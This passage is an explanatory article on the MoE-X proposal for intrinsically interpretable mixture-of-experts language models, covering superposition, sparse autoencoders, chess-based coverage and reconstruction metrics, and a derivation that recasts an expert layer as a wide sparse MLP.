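# Mixture-of-experts layers as wide sparse MLPs: the MoE-X proposal and its tests

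## Polysemantic neurons, sparse autoencoders and experts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers can inspect all of its weights, but they cannot tell from the weights why it predicts what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks by finding the internal parts that represent something and tracing how they combine. Researchers usually do this to a model that has already been trained. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead proposed MoE-X, a language model whose parts are meant to be interpretable from the start. Its main component is the mixture-of-experts layer, which engineers originally adopted to save computation.

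### The MLP layer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It keeps one vector per token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP consists of two matrices with a simple function between them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

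The input $\mathbf{x}$ has $d$ entries and the middle vector $\mathbf{z}$ has $D$, often four times as many. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a *hidden neuron*. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a template, and the row's dot product with the input (the pre-activation, $h$) measures how well the input matches that template. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds what the neuron adds to the output when it is on.

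The activation function $\sigma$ matters a good deal here because a ReLU neuron can be off, while a GELU neuron is nearly always on a little. ReLU is $\max(0, h)$, so any negative match becomes exactly zero. GELU, the function in GPT-2, is a smoothed version of the same curve, close to $h \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7h)$. At $h=-1$, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives about −0.15.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

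Because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, the single neuron is a natural unit to try to interpret. Researchers hope to find *monosemantic* neurons, which respond to one concept each. Many neurons are instead *polysemantic*, responding to several concepts, so an observer learns very little from seeing one fire. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. In language, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, one neuron may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

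The leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is some property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates with three colours. Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

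$$\mathbf{w}_1 = (1, 0), \quad \mathbf{w}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{w}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The stored point for an input is the sum of the arrows of the features present. The dot product of that point with a feature's arrow, passed through ReLU, reads the feature back.

| Features present | Dot products with the three arrows | After ReLU |
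|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The trick therefore works well if features rarely occur together. The first coordinate of the plane is a simple example of polysemanticity because it responds to all three features, with a value of 1 for the first and −½ for each of the others.

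Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks find such arrangements by themselves in training. They gave a network two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With each feature absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent it stored all five, as a pentagon. For a purely linear network the loss has roughly this shape, with $I_i$ the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ its arrow:

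$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is *interference*, which arises when arrows are not at right angles. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features. Adding a ReLU changes this trade-off because it sets negative interference to zero whenever only one feature is present. High dimensions also help because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

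It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over. But the hypothesis suggests a useful picture, described in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), of a polysemantic network as a compressed version of some larger, sparser network in which every neuron has one meaning. One can try to decompress the polysemantic network after training, or try to train the larger network instead.

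### Sparse autoencoders

Decompression is the job of the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Record a model's activation vectors $\mathbf{a}$ at one place over a great many tokens, then fit a second, small network to them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ is usually much longer than $\mathbf{a}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the total activity in $\mathbf{f}$, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries. Each column of $W_d$ is then one feature direction, and in favourable cases a person can name what each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ represents.

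A sparse autoencoder requires a second round of training for each place in the model that one wants to read, and nobody knows beforehand how many features to look for. Its reconstruction is also never exact. One can measure how much is missing by replacing $\mathbf{a}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ and running the rest of the model. When Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, its perplexity on a web-text corpus rose from 22.83 to 31.60. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss. A value of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.) They tested only one autoencoder at one layer and were proposing a rival method, and a better autoencoder may lose less. But whatever the reconstruction omits is part of how the model works, and no feature in the dictionary accounts for it.

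SAE features are also hard to trace through an MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that tracing one quickly becomes unmanageable because a feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. They instead use a *transcoder*, a wide, sparse substitute for the MLP that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. Like an SAE, a transcoder has to be fitted after the original model is trained.

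### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single MLP with $M$ smaller or equal-sized ones, the *experts*, and runs only $k$ of them for each token. Shazeer and colleagues introduced the modern, sparsely gated form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), to give a network more weights without a matching rise in computation. Expert $j$ is an ordinary MLP:

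$$f_j(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\,\mathbf{x})$$

A *router* decides which experts run. In the standard version it is one learned matrix $W_g$ with a row per expert, and it turns the token's vector into a list of *gating weights*:

$$\boldsymbol{\omega} = \text{Softmax}(\text{TopK}(W_g\,\mathbf{x})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j\, f_j(\mathbf{x})$$

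TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to $-\infty$. Softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, so the rejected experts get a weight of exactly zero and don't need to run. For example, if there are eight experts, $k=2$, and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the gating weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is then 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. Backpropagation trains the router along with the rest of the model, through the gating weights of the experts that ran.

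Left alone, this tends to go wrong. An expert that gets more tokens early on gets more training, which makes it better, which brings it more tokens. *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of expert layers in image networks, calls a balancing loss essential to prevent this *routing collapse*. The common formula, which *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) also gives in its general form, adds to the training loss

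$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\, M \sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i\, P_i$$

where $F_i$ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. If all eight experts get equal shares, the term equals $\alpha$. If one expert takes everything, it equals $8\alpha$. The coefficient is small (0.001 in MoE-X), since the pressure towards balance has nothing to do with predicting text well.

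An MoE model therefore stores more weights than it uses on any one token. The weights it uses are its *active parameters*. For example, a layer with $d=512$ might have eight experts of 2,048 hidden neurons each, of which two run on each token. Each expert has about 2.1 million weights, so the layer stores 16.8 million but uses only 4.2 million per token. To compare an MoE model fairly with a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, researchers have to say whether they are matching total or active parameters.

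### Routing sparsity and activation sparsity

Engineers who call an MoE model "sparse" mean *routing sparsity*, where only a small share of the experts runs for each token. Interpretability researchers usually care about *activation sparsity*, where few hidden neurons are non-zero, as measured by the $\ell_0$ norm of the hidden vector. Either can occur without the other. A plain ReLU MLP has no router but may have most of its neurons at zero, while an expert that uses GELU has dense activations when it runs.

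In the layer just described, routing alone turns off 12,288 of the 16,384 hidden neurons, leaving 4,096. With GELU experts, Yang and colleagues found about 4,091 non-zero neurons per token, nearly all of those remaining. With ReLU experts and an ordinary top-k router, they found about 313. Routing therefore leaves a quarter of the layer active, and ReLU reduces that to about 2 percent of the layer. A quarter of a wide layer is still a lot of neurons to interpret at once, and routing does not prevent any of them from being polysemantic.

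### Training for readable neurons

The central idea is to train a model whose own neurons are interpretable by making its hidden layer wide and sparse. If neurons take on several meanings because there are too few of them, a much wider layer can give each feature its own neuron, and sparse activity keeps the features that are present from interfering with one another. The result should resemble what an SAE produces, except that the model itself computes with these units, so there is no dictionary to fit afterwards and no accuracy is lost in reconstruction. However, doubling the width of an ordinary MLP doubles its computation, and experts are meant to address this problem.

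*Toy Models of Superposition* made the argument for experts before MoE-X. A dense layer computes every neuron on every token, including neurons for German on a page of French, so packing several rare features into one neuron saves computation. If a model computed only the neurons that fire, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would take no extra computation, and superposition would lose most of its benefit. Expert layers achieve part of this saving by skipping neurons in whole blocks, so Elhage and colleagues expected MoE models to have less superposition. They offered this as a reason for optimism but did not train an MoE model to check.

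Much the same team had earlier tried to get readable neurons by changing only the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share:

$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} * \text{softmax}(\mathbf{h})$$

SoLU leaves a vector with one large entry, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks every entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter. This discourages the model from spreading a feature over many neurons. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm after it, which rescales the vector to a standard size, restored the performance. Judges then spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the texts that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons, compared with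 35 percent of neurons in ordinary models. At 64 layers, the gap narrowed to 42 versus 33 percent.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that SoLU may have hidden the features that do not align with neurons rather than removed them. LayerNorm amplifies whatever SoLU has made small, so these features can pass through SoLU as faint activations and then be scaled back up. An informal, unblinded review of about a thousand text examples for one neuron, which seemed to represent "left" and "right", was consistent with this. The team later also lost confidence in judging neurons by the texts that activate them most, because those texts show only what a neuron means when it fires strongly. A model pushed to look interpretable by that measure can remain polysemantic at lower activations. The same objection applies to any architecture claimed to have interpretable neurons.

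*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) tested the effect of width directly. Its networks had one hidden layer and were trained to recover 512 synthetic features, about eight present at a time, from a random projection into 64 dimensions. A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its response. With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some were mostly polysemantic, while in the most monosemantic one 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Starting the neurons with a negative bias, so that weak matches leave them off, reliably led training to the monosemantic solutions.

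This is encouraging because it means a network can be made readable without losing performance, at least when it has enough neurons. The loss stopped improving much once there was a neuron for every feature, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width. Even the clean networks kept about 65 thoroughly polysemantic neurons, though, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left when the number of features present at once reached about twice the 64 dimensions.

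Jermyn and colleagues could not widen the layer efficiently. They tried deleting connections at random and keeping the gaps fixed throughout training, but even modest deletion raised the loss so much that an ordinary dense layer performed better for the same computation. They named finding a more efficient way to widen a layer as a key direction for future work. A mixture-of-experts layer instead keeps every connection inside each expert and saves computation by using a router to select which blocks of neurons to compute for each token.

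## The chess experiment on width and activation sparsity

Jermyn and colleagues invented the 512 features in their toy networks, so they could check every neuron against a known list. Ordinary text has no such list, so Yang and colleagues began with chess, where a model can learn from written games much as it would from prose, and a short program can compute facts about the board at any point. They tested whether a language model's hidden neurons match these facts better when the hidden layer is wider, and when fewer neurons are active at once.

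Their metrics come from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), in which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues devised them to compare sparse autoencoders.

### Chess games as text

A chess game in standard notation is a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". Each character is one token, from a vocabulary of 32, and the model learns to predict the next character. The training data are 16 million human games from the public database of Lichess, a chess site. Yang and colleagues used eight-layer models built like GPT-2.

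The string lists the moves but doesn't show the board. After "2.Nf3" there is a white knight on f3, but whether it is still there twenty moves later depends on the moves in between. Karvonen and colleagues studied a model of the same shape that predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces. They could also recover the board from its activations with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled examples to predict one property from a model's activations.

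A *board state property* is a yes-or-no fact about a position. The 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six white and six black) give 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Karvonen and colleagues also defined strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, but the MoE-X study uses only these 768 facts.

Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a model could guess much of the board just from how far along the string it is. Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect with an SAE on the first layer, where the model has hardly any information about the board. The SAE's board reconstruction score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left those pieces out. They therefore score only pieces away from their starting squares, and they ignore empty squares.

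### Coverage

To treat a neuron as a detector, one has to decide when it counts as on. Let $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $f_i^{\max}$ the largest value it takes on the data. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the detector is

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 40 positions, and 30 of them have a white knight on f3. There are 50 positions with a white knight on f3 in all. The detector's *precision* is the share of its firings that are correct, 30/40 = 0.75. Its *recall* is the share of the knights that it finds, 30/50 = 0.6. The F1 score combines the two:

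$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. *Coverage* takes the best F1 score that any neuron reaches for each fact $g$, and averages over the whole set of facts $G$:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

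Coverage is 1 if every fact has a neuron that detects it perfectly, but it can be above 0 even if no neuron detects anything. For example, if a fact holds in a tenth of all positions, a neuron that is always on has precision 0.1 and recall 1, so its F1 score is 0.18.

The threshold partly addresses the objection to judging neurons by their strongest activations alone. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and found that the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. At those settings, coverage includes most of a neuron's activation range, so it is a stricter test than looking at the neuron's top few examples. At 0.1 or 0.2, it can still miss what the neuron does in the lowest tenth or fifth of that range.

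### Board reconstruction

A neuron that detects a combination of pieces adds little to coverage. Suppose five neurons each fire on a different ten of the 50 positions with a white knight on f3, perhaps because each also requires a pawn on a particular square. Each neuron has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, which gives it an F1 score of 0.33. Together, however, the five neurons detect the knight in all 50 positions.

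*Board reconstruction* is meant to capture this. Using 1,000 training games, Karvonen and colleagues list for each feature all the facts that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. They then predict the board in 1,000 other games by a simple rule:

$$P_g(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = 1 \text{ for some feature } i \text{ with precision} \geq 0.95 \text{ for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

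The score is the average F1 of the predicted board $P(\mathbf{x})$ against the true board $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in D_{\text{test}}} \max_t F_1\big(P(\mathbf{x});\, \mathbf{b}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

For example, if a board has 20 pieces that count and the rule names 18, 17 of them correctly, that board's F1 score is 0.89. Together, the five knight neurons above would get the knight right on every position. The neuron with precision 0.75 would contribute nothing, although its F1 score is twice that of any of the five.

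One feature can also pass the precision test for several facts. Karvonen describes an example in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the work. When one SAE feature was active at all, there was a 98 percent chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79 percent chance of a black bishop on g4. The chance of the bishop rose to 98 percent when the feature was above half its maximum, so at that threshold the feature is precise for both pieces. Board reconstruction uses it for both, so a high reconstruction score does not require each neuron to have one meaning, and coverage is the closer measure of monosemanticity.

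### Scores for probes and autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues applied both metrics to activations after the sixth of their chess model's eight layers:

| What they tested | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Best SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The probes show that a linear classifier can recover nearly all the information about the board from the activations. But the probes were trained with the correct labels, while an SAE has to find the same facts without them. The random model shows that a large dictionary of features is not enough for a good score, at least when the underlying activations contain little information about the board.

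The SAE's two scores differ because many of its features detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The table gives the best scores from more than 500 SAEs, but the exact values are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives lower best scores for the same facts, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

None of these tests uses the model's own neurons. Karvonen added a comparison with them after submitting the paper. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that board reconstruction works "surprisingly well" on the raw MLP neurons of layer 6, although SAEs do better. The post also warns that nobody knows what the maximum coverage should be. If the model represents the board in configurations, a perfectly faithful set of features could have coverage well below 1.

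### Wider hidden layers

In their first study, Yang and colleagues calculated coverage for the hidden neurons of layer 6 in models of different widths. The hidden layer has $D = \alpha d$ neurons, where $\alpha$ is usually 4. They varied $d$ over four sizes, each double the last, with $\alpha$ fixed at 4. They also varied $\alpha$ over 2, 4, 8 and 16 with $d$ fixed at 512, which gives hidden layers of 1,024 to 8,192 neurons.

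Coverage rose both ways, but for a given model size it rose more when Yang and colleagues increased $\alpha$. The model with $\alpha = 16$ reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 features trained on the model with $\alpha = 4$. They conclude that a wider hidden layer makes a model more interpretable, and that a wide enough one outperforms an SAE. They attribute this to reduced superposition.

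The trouble is that coverage takes a maximum over neurons. If $A$ is a set of neurons and $B$ contains all of $A$ plus some others, then for every fact $g$

$$\max_{i \in B} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)\ \geq\ \max_{i \in A} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

so adding neurons to a given set can never lower its coverage, whatever the new neurons do. This does not guarantee that a wider model scores higher, because training a wider model produces a different network and not the old one with extra neurons attached. But the wider model has more chances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one neuron in 5,000 happens to detect a given fact with an F1 score above 0.5, and that this rate is the same at every width. A layer of 2,048 neurons then has a 34 percent chance of containing such a neuron, while a layer of 8,192 has an 81 percent chance. Coverage would rise a good deal without the typical neuron becoming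 any cleaner.

Most neurons don't affect the coverage score. Each of the 768 facts has one best neuron, so at least 7,424 of the 8,192 neurons in the widest model could respond to any mix of unrelated things without changing the score. Coverage is therefore useful for judging how likely one is to find a good neuron for a given fact, but it doesn't measure the chance that a randomly chosen neuron has a clear meaning.

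The finding that $\alpha$ matters more than $d$ has the same problem. Each layer has about $4d^2$ attention weights and $2\alpha d^2$ MLP weights. A model with $\alpha = 4$ needs a $d$ of about 887 to have as many weights as the model with $\alpha = 16$ and $d = 512$, and it has about 3,550 hidden neurons per layer instead of 8,192. Increasing $\alpha$ therefore gives more neurons for the same size of model. This should help if the superposition account is right, but it should also help simply because there are more neurons to choose from.

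Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and with 8,192 features. The larger ones scored better on the researchers' coverage and reconstruction metrics, while the usual measures of SAE quality showed no difference. The researchers had expected larger SAEs to be better, so they took this as evidence for their metrics. But some of the difference could come from having twice as many candidate features.

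The number of neurons probably does not explain all of the coverage. The SAE on the random model had thousands of features and a coverage of only 0.11, so most of the 0.53 must reflect something that the chess model learned about the board. The first study reports coverage only for full layers, so it is unclear how much of the *increase* with width comes from cleaner neurons. One test would be to draw the same number of neurons at random from each model, say 1,024, and compare the coverage of those samples. If cleaner neurons were responsible, the samples from wide models should score higher too. However, a wide model might also spread its board facts over more neurons and use the rest for something else, in which case a sample of 1,024 would miss many of the precise neurons. Measuring the share of neurons that are precise for at least one fact would help to separate these cases.

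Board reconstruction is less vulnerable to this problem. Adding neurons can only add pieces to the predicted board, so recall never falls, but some of those pieces may be false positives, which lower precision. A larger set of neurons can therefore score worse. Board reconstruction would have been a useful second measure of the effect of width.

### The comparison with the autoencoder

The 0.53 score comes from 8,192 neurons and the 0.45 score from 4,096 SAE features, so the larger set has the advantage just described. In Yang and colleagues' main chess comparison, a dense GELU model with 4,096 hidden neurons has a coverage of 0.356, well below the SAE with the same number of features. The 0.53 is also higher than the 0.48 of Karvonen's best SAE, but that SAE was trained on a different model. The claim that wide layers beat SAEs therefore depends on one model at the top of the size range.

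Yang and colleagues also trained the SAE on activations from a different place, the *residual stream*, which is the running vector to which every attention step and MLP adds its output. By layer 6 this vector contains what all the earlier layers have contributed, whereas the hidden neurons are inside a single MLP and don't have to represent facts that this MLP doesn't use. It is hard to say whether this difference favours the SAE or the neurons. The probes show that almost the whole board can be recovered from the residual stream, which should help the SAE, but the SAE also has to use features to represent everything else stored there. A direct test of whether neurons are as readable as SAE features would take both from the same MLP.

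Yang and colleagues describe the model with $\alpha = 4$ plus its SAE as similar in total parameters to the model with $\alpha = 16$, but the sizes they give are not similar. Leaving out embeddings, the model with $\alpha = 4$ has about 25 million weights and its SAE adds about 4 million, while the model with $\alpha = 16$ has about 75 million. Even with an SAE of that size for each of the eight layers, the smaller model's total would be only about 59 million.

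### Training time and depth

Yang and colleagues also tracked coverage during training, in a model with $d = 512$ and $\alpha = 4$. Coverage generally rose, and it kept rising after the validation loss had levelled off. This is some of the better evidence that coverage measures more than the number of neurons, because that number stays constant during training and only the weights change. As in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, loss alone does not show how interpretable a model is.

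A comparison between two architectures is fair only if both have had enough training. When Yang and colleagues trained a dense model for longer, its coverage rose from 0.356 to 0.377 and its reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.674. Differences of that size between two models could come from the training schedule alone.

Board reconstruction also varied by layer. It rose through the first layers, peaked at layer 6 of the eight, and then declined, so the MoE-X study used layer 6 throughout. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that scores for linear probes, SAEs and raw MLP neurons all follow the same trend from layer to layer. A plausible reason for such a peak is that the early layers are still assembling characters into moves and moves into a position, while the last layers turn the position into a prediction of the next character. However, the MoE-X curve comes from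 the model with $\alpha = 4$, and a wider model might peak at another layer.

### Sparser activations

The second study varies how many hidden neurons are active. Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU, or used a TopK activation, which keeps only the $k$ largest hidden activations, much as a standard router keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring experts. They also tried an $\ell_1$ penalty, like the one in SAE training, but dropped it because it was hard to tune and did little to reduce the number of non-zero neurons.

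At several model sizes, the sparser versions usually had better coverage, and the gain was larger in larger models. This result is more convincing than the one on width because GELU and ReLU layers of the same size have the same number of neurons, so neither has more neurons from which to take the maximum. ReLU also doesn't improve the score just by cutting off weak activations. GELU's output is positive exactly when its input is positive, so at a threshold of 0 the same neuron would count as on in the same positions under either function. If ReLU raises coverage, it must do so mainly by changing the weights the model learns.

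TopK, by contrast, can switch off a neuron whose input is positive. This may raise precision by removing weak, spurious firings and lower recall by removing correct ones.

Activation sparsity usually helps in dense chess models, but not always. In Yang and colleagues' main chess comparison, the dense ReLU model has lower coverage than the dense GELU model, 0.312 against 0.356.

The sparsest models did not always have the best coverage either, and Yang and colleagues found the best level of sparsity difficult to identify. Too much sparsity may hurt because it leaves too few active neurons to represent every piece. Suppose 20 pieces on a board are away from their starting squares, and the layer can have only ten active neurons. If each neuron stands for one piece on one square, at most half of the pieces can have an active neuron. Average recall is then at most 0.5, and a detector with that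 recall has an F1 score of at most 0.67 even if it never fires wrongly. The model can get around the limit by using neurons that stand for combinations of pieces, but this lowers coverage too. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that both of their metrics for SAEs were best at intermediate settings, where the SAE reconstructed the model's activations well with few active features.

Making a dense layer sparse in this way does not reduce the compute needed to run it. The model with $\alpha = 16$ still uses all its weights on every character, about three times as many as the model with $\alpha = 4$.

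## Rewriting an expert layer as one wide sparse MLP

An expert layer avoids the heavy computation of the widest chess model because it computes only some of its neurons for each token. But the chess studies tested models with one hidden layer per block, and an expert layer has several small ones whose outputs the router combines. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrite the expert layer as one wide MLP with a single hidden vector, so that they can apply the same reasoning and metrics to it.

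### The derivation

Suppose the layer has $M$ experts with $D$ hidden neurons each, and let $\mathbf{z}^{(j)} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\mathbf{x})$ be the hidden vector of expert $j$. The layer's output is then

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\,\mathbf{z}^{(j)}\right)$$

A gating weight is a single number, so it makes no difference whether one multiplies by it after the output matrix or before:

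$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)} \left(\omega_j\,\mathbf{z}^{(j)}\right)$$

Now put the $M$ output matrices side by side, and stack the scaled hidden vectors in the same order:

$$W_{\text{dec}} = \left[\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(1)}\ \cdots\ W_{\text{dec}}^{(M)}\,\right], \qquad \mathbf{z} = \begin{bmatrix} \omega_1 \mathbf{z}^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \omega_M \mathbf{z}^{(M)} \end{bmatrix}$$

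The wide matrix has $d$ rows and $MD$ columns, and the stacked vector has $MD$ entries. Their product multiplies each block of columns by the matching block of entries and adds up the results, which is the same sum as before:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

The expert layer therefore has one hidden layer of $MD$ neurons. If the router does not select an expert, that expert's gating weight and its whole block of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero.

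### A small example

In this example, the layer has three ReLU experts with two neurons each, and a router that runs one expert per token. For the input $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2)$, the router picks expert 2 with a gating weight of 0.5.

| Neuron | Expert | Row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ | Pre-activation | Entry of $\mathbf{z}$ | Column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | (1, 0) |
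| 2 | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | (1, 3) |
| 4 | 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 5 | 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 6 | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |

In the original form, expert 2 has the hidden vector (4, 0) and the output 4 × (1, 3) = (4, 12), which the router halves to (2, 6). In the rewritten form, $\mathbf{z}$ is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), which gives the same output, 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6). The table includes the pre-activations of experts 1 and 3 only for comparison, since a real layer would not compute them.

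A gating weight of 0.5 is possible here only if the router applies softmax to all three scores before selecting an expert. If it selects first, as in the earlier formula, a single selected expert always has a weight of 1.

### Earlier uses of the derivation

Yang and colleagues note that *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (Liu, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) had given a similar derivation. The paper treats an MLP as a memory in which each neuron's input row is a key and its output column is the corresponding value. An expert layer is then one large memory divided into blocks, with all the neurons in a block sharing a gating weight. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which designs predict text best for a given amount of computation, and did not examine what the neurons represent.

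Because they viewed experts as blocks of neurons, they tested how block size affects perplexity while keeping 4,096 of 65,536 neurons active. When they assigned tokens to blocks at random, going from blocks of 4,096 neurons to single neurons lowered perplexity from 15.75 to 15.35. When they chose the blocks with the highest average activation, the same change lowered it from 15.56 to 14.69. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of neuron combinations that smaller blocks allow. There are only 16 ways to choose one block of 4,096, but 496 ways to choose two blocks of 2,048.

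The same limit applies to MoE-X. Its router picks two of eight experts, so only 28 sets of neurons can be available for a token. In a wide dense layer, by contrast, any neuron can be active together with any other.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a router, Avg-K, that averages each block's input rows and runs the blocks whose averages best match the token. With blocks of 64 neurons, Avg-K reached a perplexity of 14.80, compared with 16.45 for the Switch Transformer, a standard MoE design, with blocks of 4,096. Its advantage depended on small blocks, since Avg-K scored 16.44 with blocks of 4,096. The MoE-X router uses the same averages to look for experts with few active neurons instead.

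Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, wrote much the same sum with ReLU experts, also to save computation. In a small dense language model with ReLU, they had found that fewer than 200 of the 2,053 hidden neurons in each layer were non-zero, and they concluded that one could skip most of them without losing much.

### Where the rewritten layer differs from an ordinary MLP

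The MoE-X paper's abstract calls the rewritten layer an "equivalent sparse, large MLP". The equivalence is exact on the output side, for any activation function. The input side differs because an ordinary MLP would compute every neuron from its own pre-activation. In the example, an ordinary ReLU layer with the same six neurons would have the hidden vector (3, 0, 4, 0, 2, 1) and the output (12, 13). Neurons 1, 5 and 6 are active in the ordinary layer but stay at zero in the expert layer because the router did not choose their experts.

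The difference is probably large. In the chess model with ReLU experts and an ordinary router, about 313 of the 4,096 neurons that run are non-zero. If neurons in the six experts that don't run were non-zero at the same rate, an ordinary layer with the same weights would have about 1,250 non-zero neurons.

With ReLU, one can write the difference as a single extra factor. For a neuron in expert $j$ with pre-activation $h$, and a gating weight that is zero or positive,

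$$\omega_j\,\text{ReLU}(h) = \text{ReLU}(\omega_j\,h)$$

The whole layer is therefore

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}\big(\Omega(\mathbf{x})\,W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}\big)$$

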